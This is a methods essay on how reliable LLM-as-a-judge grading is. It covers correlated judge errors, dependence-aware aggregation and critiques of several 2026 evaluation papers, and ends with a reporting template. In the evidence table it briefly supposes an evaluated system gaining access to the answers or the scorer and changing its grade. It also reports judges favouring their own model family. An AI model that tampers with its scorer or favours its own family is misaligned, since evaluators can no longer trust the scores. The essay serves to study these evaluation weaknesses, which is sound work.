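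Suppose half of the answers are correct, and two graders each misjudge 10% of the correct answers and 50% of the incorrect ones. Each grader is then wrong on 30% of all answers, so if their errors were independent across all answers, both would be wrong on 9%. But if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 1% of the correct answers and 25% of the incorrect ones, or 13% overall. The extra overlap arises only because incorrect answers are harder for both graders.

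Corrada-Emmanuel also warns that counting equations and unknowns does not settle whether there is a solution, because the equations are not linear. There is always at least one ambiguity, because if we swap the labels "correct" and "incorrect", a set of mostly wrong graders can produce the same verdicts as a set of mostly right ones. The evaluator therefore has to assume the graders are better than chance.

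Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Without it, the evaluator would have to estimate 15 unknowns from the same seven figures. The unknowns are the share of correct answers, seven probabilities for how the three graders' verdicts combine on correct answers, and seven more for incorrect answers.

In the earlier example, the judge and the staff both wrongly pass the 100 answers that give the old December deadline. Suppose the shop adds a third grader that uses the current policy and is always right.

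| Judge | Staff | Third grader | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 600 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 100 |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 300 |

A calculation that assumes graders' errors are independent given the truth fits these counts perfectly. In its solution, 700 answers are correct, the judge and the staff never err, and the third grader fails 100 correct answers. Under that assumption, graders agree more than chance would predict only because they track the truth. The calculation therefore counts the agreement caused by the old page as accuracy and counts the third grader's 100 correct verdicts as errors.

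The same assumption can reverse the verdict on a single answer, even if the evaluator knows each judge's error rates exactly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrate this with an Ising model, which physicists first used to study magnets. In their version, the probability of a set of verdicts is

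P(J | Y = y) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

Here Y is the true label, and Jⱼ is 1 if judge j passes the answer and 0 otherwise. The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to pass answers, which can depend on y. The second sum covers every pair of judges. A positive Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k more likely to both pass an answer, and a negative Wⱼₖ makes this less likely. If every W is zero, the judges are independent given the true label.

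In their example, half of the answers are correct. Judge 1 fails a particular answer, while judges 2 and 3 pass it.

| | Frequency of these verdicts on correct answers | Frequency on incorrect answers | Inferred chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.02% | 0.48% | 3.8% |
| Assuming independence | 7.0% | 0.23% | 96.8% |

Both rows use the same true pass rates for each judge. They differ because judges 2 and 3 both pass only 0.03% of correct answers but about 1% of incorrect ones. When both pass an answer, that is therefore strong evidence that it is wrong. Multiplying their separate pass rates discards this information.

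The example is artificial and proves only that a reversal is possible. Judges 1 and 3 pass incorrect answers much more often than correct ones, and this combination of verdicts occurs on only about one answer in 400. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a result for judges who are each better than chance. In their model, most of the judges sometimes fail the same correct answer. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence that the answer is incorrect. If half of all answers are correct and the judges collectively reject a fifth of the correct ones, the method's error rate will stay near 10% however many judges the evaluator adds.

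Accounting for dependence also improved accuracy with real judges. The researchers combined ten language models' verdicts on the relevance of search passages, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries, using methods fitted without the true labels. A weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent was right 82.0%, 69.4% and 73.7% of the time, respectively. An Ising model in which the links between judges could vary with the true label reached 91.2%, 79.2% and 80.1%. This fits Kohli's finding that nine judges can carry about as much information as two independent ones.

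Three graders are too few to fit that kind of Ising model, which would have 13 unknowns and only seven figures to estimate them from. With five graders, there are 31 of each, but equal numbers do not guarantee a unique solution. A larger panel also cannot detect a mistake that all its members make, because no verdict reveals it. The accuracy figures for the ten judges have a related limit because they depend on the datasets' own labels. For example, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it as toxic.

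The third grader is most useful to the shop for finding answers worth investigating. The shop doesn't need to assume independence to check a few of the 100 answers on which this grader disagrees with the judge and the staff.

### Comparing verdicts with later outcomes

For some answers, later events show what the correct verdict was. If the assistant tells a customer it is too late to return her coat and the warehouse accepts the coat a week later under the normal policy, the answer was probably wrong, even if the judge and the staff both passed it. The shop can look for such cases by matching the assistant's answers with its refund records.

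Suppose the assistant gives 100 customers the old deadline, and 80 give up while 20 send their goods back anyway and receive a refund. Those 20 refunds are enough to expose the wrong rule, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the assistant is wrong, because most customers who wrongly hear "no" leave no record. A customer who wrongly hears "yes" is more likely to send a parcel and have the warehouse refuse it, so that kind of mistake will appear more often in the records. To estimate the overall error rate, the shop would have to draw a random sample of answers and ask the warehouse what it would have decided in each case.

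Outcomes also take time. The shop may not discover a mistake about December deliveries until January, when it may already have replaced the judge.

The records can also be wrong. The warehouse may accept a late return out of goodwill, or refuse a valid one because its staff use the same outdated page. If the staff can see the assistant's answer before deciding, they may refuse the coat because of it, and the record will then seem to confirm the mistake.

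## Stating and checking a claim that a judge is independent

If an organization says only that its judge is independent, readers can't tell which checks it has made. A more useful claim includes the evidence and is limited to what that evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system had no access to the answers or the scorer | The system did not change its grade through that access | The criterion, and any of the judge's verdicts |
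| The judge comes from a different model family | The judge had no answers from its own family to favour | Errors that models from different families share |
| The judge agrees with labels from its own sources | The judge applies the criterion much as the labellers do | Mistakes in those sources |
| The judge agrees with labels from outside sources | The judge has these error rates for this system and this kind of item | Mistakes that the outside labellers also make |
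| A blind audit of answers on which the judge and the labels agree finds few errors | At most a stated share of the agreed verdicts is wrong | Errors that the auditor misses, or that are too rare for the sample |

Each row of the table needs its own evidence. Low error rates in February, for example, are little evidence about a system that gains access to the scorer in March. Readers can use the table to check claims from three 2026 papers.

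### A judge corrected against a psychologist

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) built a judge that grades how safely chatbots respond to people who may be in distress. They call it "independent by structure". They argue that a judge trained by an AI company shares that company's blind spots, whereas theirs answers to a psychologist. They also paid for the study themselves.

The psychologist scored 201 messages, but those scores are not the labels that the judge learned from. The labels come from three commercial judges: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Keeman and Keeman compared these judges with the psychologist and then gave each one a weight for each quality they wanted to grade. For empathy, the weights were 0.25 for GPT, 0.60 for Claude and 0.15 for Gemini. If the three judges scored a reply 4, 3 and 5, its label would be

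0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.55.

A weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it. In one conversation, a user was holding blades, and the chatbot replied warmly but did not try to get help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 out of 5 for empathy, while the lowest score from the three judges was 4. No choice of weights could bring the label averaged from their scores below 4. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge this and say that the three judges behind the labels limit the accuracy of their own judge.

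They used the labels to fine-tune Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Agreement with the labels on the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.75, measured as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures measure agreement with labels from the same source as the training labels. The test also covered all 3,000 messages in the study, which seem to include most of the training messages, so the gain may be smaller on new conversations. The judge's reported 92% detection rate for crises is also limited by the labels, because it counts only crises that the labels flagged.

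Keeman and Keeman also claim that their judge grades more faithfully than any single commercial judge because of how they constructed the labels, but their figures do not support this. The GPT and Claude judges agree with the same labels at about 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the new judge. That comparison favours the commercial judges because their scores went into the labels, so it does not show which judge is closest to the psychologist.

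The commercial judges in the study mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained a crisis (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80) but not on empathy (0.24). Gemini failed 9.7% of the replies to crises, while Claude failed 30.8%, so a simple average of the judges could hide serious failures. Gemini also scored messages from its own model family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, but it scored all messages about 0.7 points higher on average, so favouritism explains only part of that difference.

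Keeman and Keeman state that they relied on a single psychologist, who works for their lab and helped design the grading scheme, and that a study with more raters is under way. For now, their evidence supports the claim that the fine-tuned judge follows a blend of three commercial judges better than the original Gemma model did. To show that it follows clinical judgement, they would have to compare it with ratings from psychologists who had no part in choosing the weights.

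### A second judge from another family

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents share the right information with the right colleagues. In one scenario, a human resources agent has to plan layoffs with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grades the conversations, and three of the six models tested are also from OpenAI.

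To check for favouritism, YS and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade 360 conversations covering three of the six models, each with four ways of prompting the agents. The two judges' rankings of the 12 combinations had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that this "rules out evaluator–target affinity".

The result is good evidence that the ranking does not depend heavily on which of these two judges is used. But the two judges' rankings were not identical, although the paper says in one place that they were. If every combination swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.96. The reported correlation is lower, so the rankings differed by more than that.

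A ranking can also stay the same when a judge favours one model family. If a fair judge gives an OpenAI agent 50 points and a Llama agent 40, a judge that adds five points for OpenAI agents gives them 55 and 40, and the order does not change. To detect this bias, an evaluator has to check whether the gap between the agents' scores changes with the judge.

Even a perfect test for favouritism would not rule out errors that both judges share, and here both judges used the same criterion. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios, decided which facts each agent could share and which were private, and then corrected its own work in a second pass. If GPT-5.2 wrongly marked the dates of an employee's medical leave as public, both judges would give credit to an agent that announced them to everyone.

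Four people reviewed the 160 scenarios, 40 each, and found four errors. They checked that each scenario was consistent, for instance that every fact an agent had to withhold was labeled "private". Their guidelines did not cover whether the labels were reasonable, so they could have missed the medical leave dates.

Two of the paper's researchers also checked the judge by marking each of GPT-5.2's decisions in 30 conversations as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and found 94.7% of them correct. This is useful evidence about application errors, although both had helped write the paper and could see each verdict before marking it. For privacy violations, accuracy was only 82.1%, which they attribute to the judge flagging harmless mentions of a topic. The privacy judge lists only the violations it finds, so checking its list may not reveal the ones it missed.

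Together, these checks support the claim that GPT-5.2 usually applies its scenarios' privacy labels as the researchers would, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks the agents similarly. Testing the labels themselves would require people with relevant experience to decide which facts are private without seeing GPT-5.2's decisions.

### A judge tested on 109 criteria

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The rubric has 129 criteria, such as stating units and keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. Simple rules check 20 of them, including whether the final answers are right, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109.

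The researchers tested the judge on each of those 109 criteria. For each, they adapted a task's reference solution to make one workbook that met the criterion and another that deliberately violated it. The judge graded each workbook three times and made 12 mistakes in 654 verdicts, which is 98.2% accuracy. It reported a violation in one of the 327 verdicts on workbooks that met the criterion, and missed the violation in 11 of the 327 verdicts on workbooks that had one.

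This is a careful test of how the judge applies the criteria, because the person who planted each violation knew the correct verdict. But it cannot establish the judge's accuracy on any single criterion. A judge that missed 30% of the ways to violate a criterion would still have a 70% chance of catching the one planted example, and grading that example three times adds little information. Poeltl and colleagues also adjusted the judge's inputs after early validation runs and added notes on criteria it had misread, so the 98.2% probably partly reflects tuning to the test examples.

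In a second test, on real work, experts graded 12 workbooks from four agents on every applicable criterion, and the researchers compared the results with 1,152 of the judge's verdicts. The judge was right 96.4% of the time. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook met. It missed 11.1% of the violations, up from 3.4% in the first test. These rates imply that the workbooks had about 220 violations and that the judge missed about 25.

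The researchers then used the false-alarm rate to set their pass mark. A workbook passes if its final answers are right and the judge finds no more than a few violations at each level of importance. They calculated that a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time, assuming the judge's errors on different criteria are independent. This is a good use of a measured error rate because it keeps a few false alarms from failing good work.

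They also tested for self-preference by comparing the gap between two agents under two judges. An agent based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 11.28 points below one based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and 11.58 points below it with Fable 5.1 as the judge. The 0.30-point difference between these gaps was well within the margin of error. This is a better test than comparing rankings, although it covers only one pair of agents.

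None of these tests shows whether the criteria are right. The experts who graded the 12 workbooks appear to come from the same four-person team that developed the rubric and the tasks. Both the experts and the judge could also see the reference solutions. This does little harm for many criteria. For example, the researchers chose the convention that costs must appear as negative numbers and gave it to every agent in advance.

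A mistake in a reference answer would be more serious. One task has 130 questions, and an agent fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. If the reference solution had one wrong answer, every agent that answered that question correctly would fail. Poeltl and colleagues reduced this risk by having people and language models review the tasks, and accepted a task only after at least two review runs found no errors. But FrontierMath still had many errors after experts vetted it.

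The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. The researchers call the pass rates upper bounds because the judge misses some violations, but mistakes in the reference answers would lower them. The pass rates also depend on the team's view of what makes a spreadsheet acceptable. To test that view, finance professionals from outside the team could decide which workbooks they would accept at work, without seeing the rubric or the judge's verdicts.

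### A minimum report

An evaluator could publish five entries with every score that depends on a judge, so that readers don't have to reconstruct this information from appendices. The last column shows the shop's entries before it discovers the problem with its policy page.

| Entry | What to state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label provenance | Who labelled the gold set, from what material, and whether they had seen any verdicts | Two members of the returns team, from last year's policy page, without seeing the verdicts |
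| Judge version | Model, prompt, rubric, settings, pass threshold and date | The February version, with a saved copy of the prompt and rubric |
| Error rates for each system, with intervals | Sensitivity, specificity and the number of labels behind each | Sensitivity 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95) from 120 correct answers; specificity 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) from 80 incorrect ones |
| Overlap of sources | Anything that went into both the judge and the labels | Last year's policy page |
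| Outside audit | Who relabelled which answers, what they could see and what they found | None |

The claim has to give the judge's exact version, not just "Gemini", because closely related models can behave very differently as judges. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from 50%. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

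Estimating a judge's error rate separately for each system requires enough labels for each one. The 12 workbooks in the spreadsheet study are enough for a rough overall rate. But they came from four agents, and an average of three workbooks each is too few to reliably compare the judge's accuracy between agents.

With these entries, the shop can claim only that its judge applies the rubric much as its staff do. Nobody outside the shop has checked the policy page, so it cannot yet claim that about 60% of the assistant's answers are correct.

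An audit would allow a stronger claim. Suppose the shop corrects the policy page and relabels the gold set, and the judge still agrees with the labels on 82% of the answers. The returns manager then relabels 59 of the agreed answers without seeing the verdicts and finds no mistakes. If the manager recognises every mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, which is about 4% of all answers (0.05 × 0.82). Even if the judge is wrong on every disputed answer, its overall error rate is then at most about 22% (18% + 4%), ignoring sampling error in the 82%.

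### What Evaluation Cards add

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public system they built to collect AI evaluation results and show which information is missing. They developed its framework from 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Part of what they recommend overlaps with the minimum report. Their framework has a group of items called "scoring & validation", and the version for researchers displays the judge's configuration when a language model does the grading. The system also computes four signals for readers:

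- Reproducibility flags missing settings that someone would need to run the evaluation again.
- Reporting completeness measures how much of a benchmark's documentation exists.
- Provenance records whether the developer or somebody else reported the result, along with known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability flags differences in setup, and scores for the same model that differ by more than 5%.

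None of the four signals measures how often a judge is wrong. Reuel and colleagues note that the completeness score reflects "adequacy not rigor", and that the provenance signal relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship to the developer. The comparability signal can reveal a problem when two organisations get different scores. But if both use the same faulty answer key, their scores may match and the system won't flag the problem.

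The system could still be a good place to publish a judge's error rates. It records each score under a specific benchmark, subset and metric instead of a broad name such as "MATH", so an evaluator could report separate error rates for algebra and geometry. The project also has a process for proposing new fields.

Current reporting is far from this standard. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them.

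### Independence from the developer

An outside auditor, or an outside evaluator working inside an AI company, has less reason than the company's own staff to want a good score. This helps, but it does not make the auditor's judge accurate. Keeman and Keeman paid for their own study and have no ties to the companies whose models they graded. Poeltl and colleagues acknowledge support from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run 12 of the 20 agents they tested. Yet Poeltl and colleagues have much better evidence that their judge is accurate, because they compared it with experts' verdicts on real work.

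ISO/IEC 17025 covers conflicts of interest and accuracy in separate clauses, and both issues also arise with laws that require audits and companies' promises to admit outside evaluators. A rule about who may conduct an audit protects against conflicts of interest. To address accuracy as well, it would have to require auditors to measure and publish their judges' error rates, with the source of the labels. Otherwise, an auditor with no ties to the developer could follow every rule and still grade from an outdated policy page.
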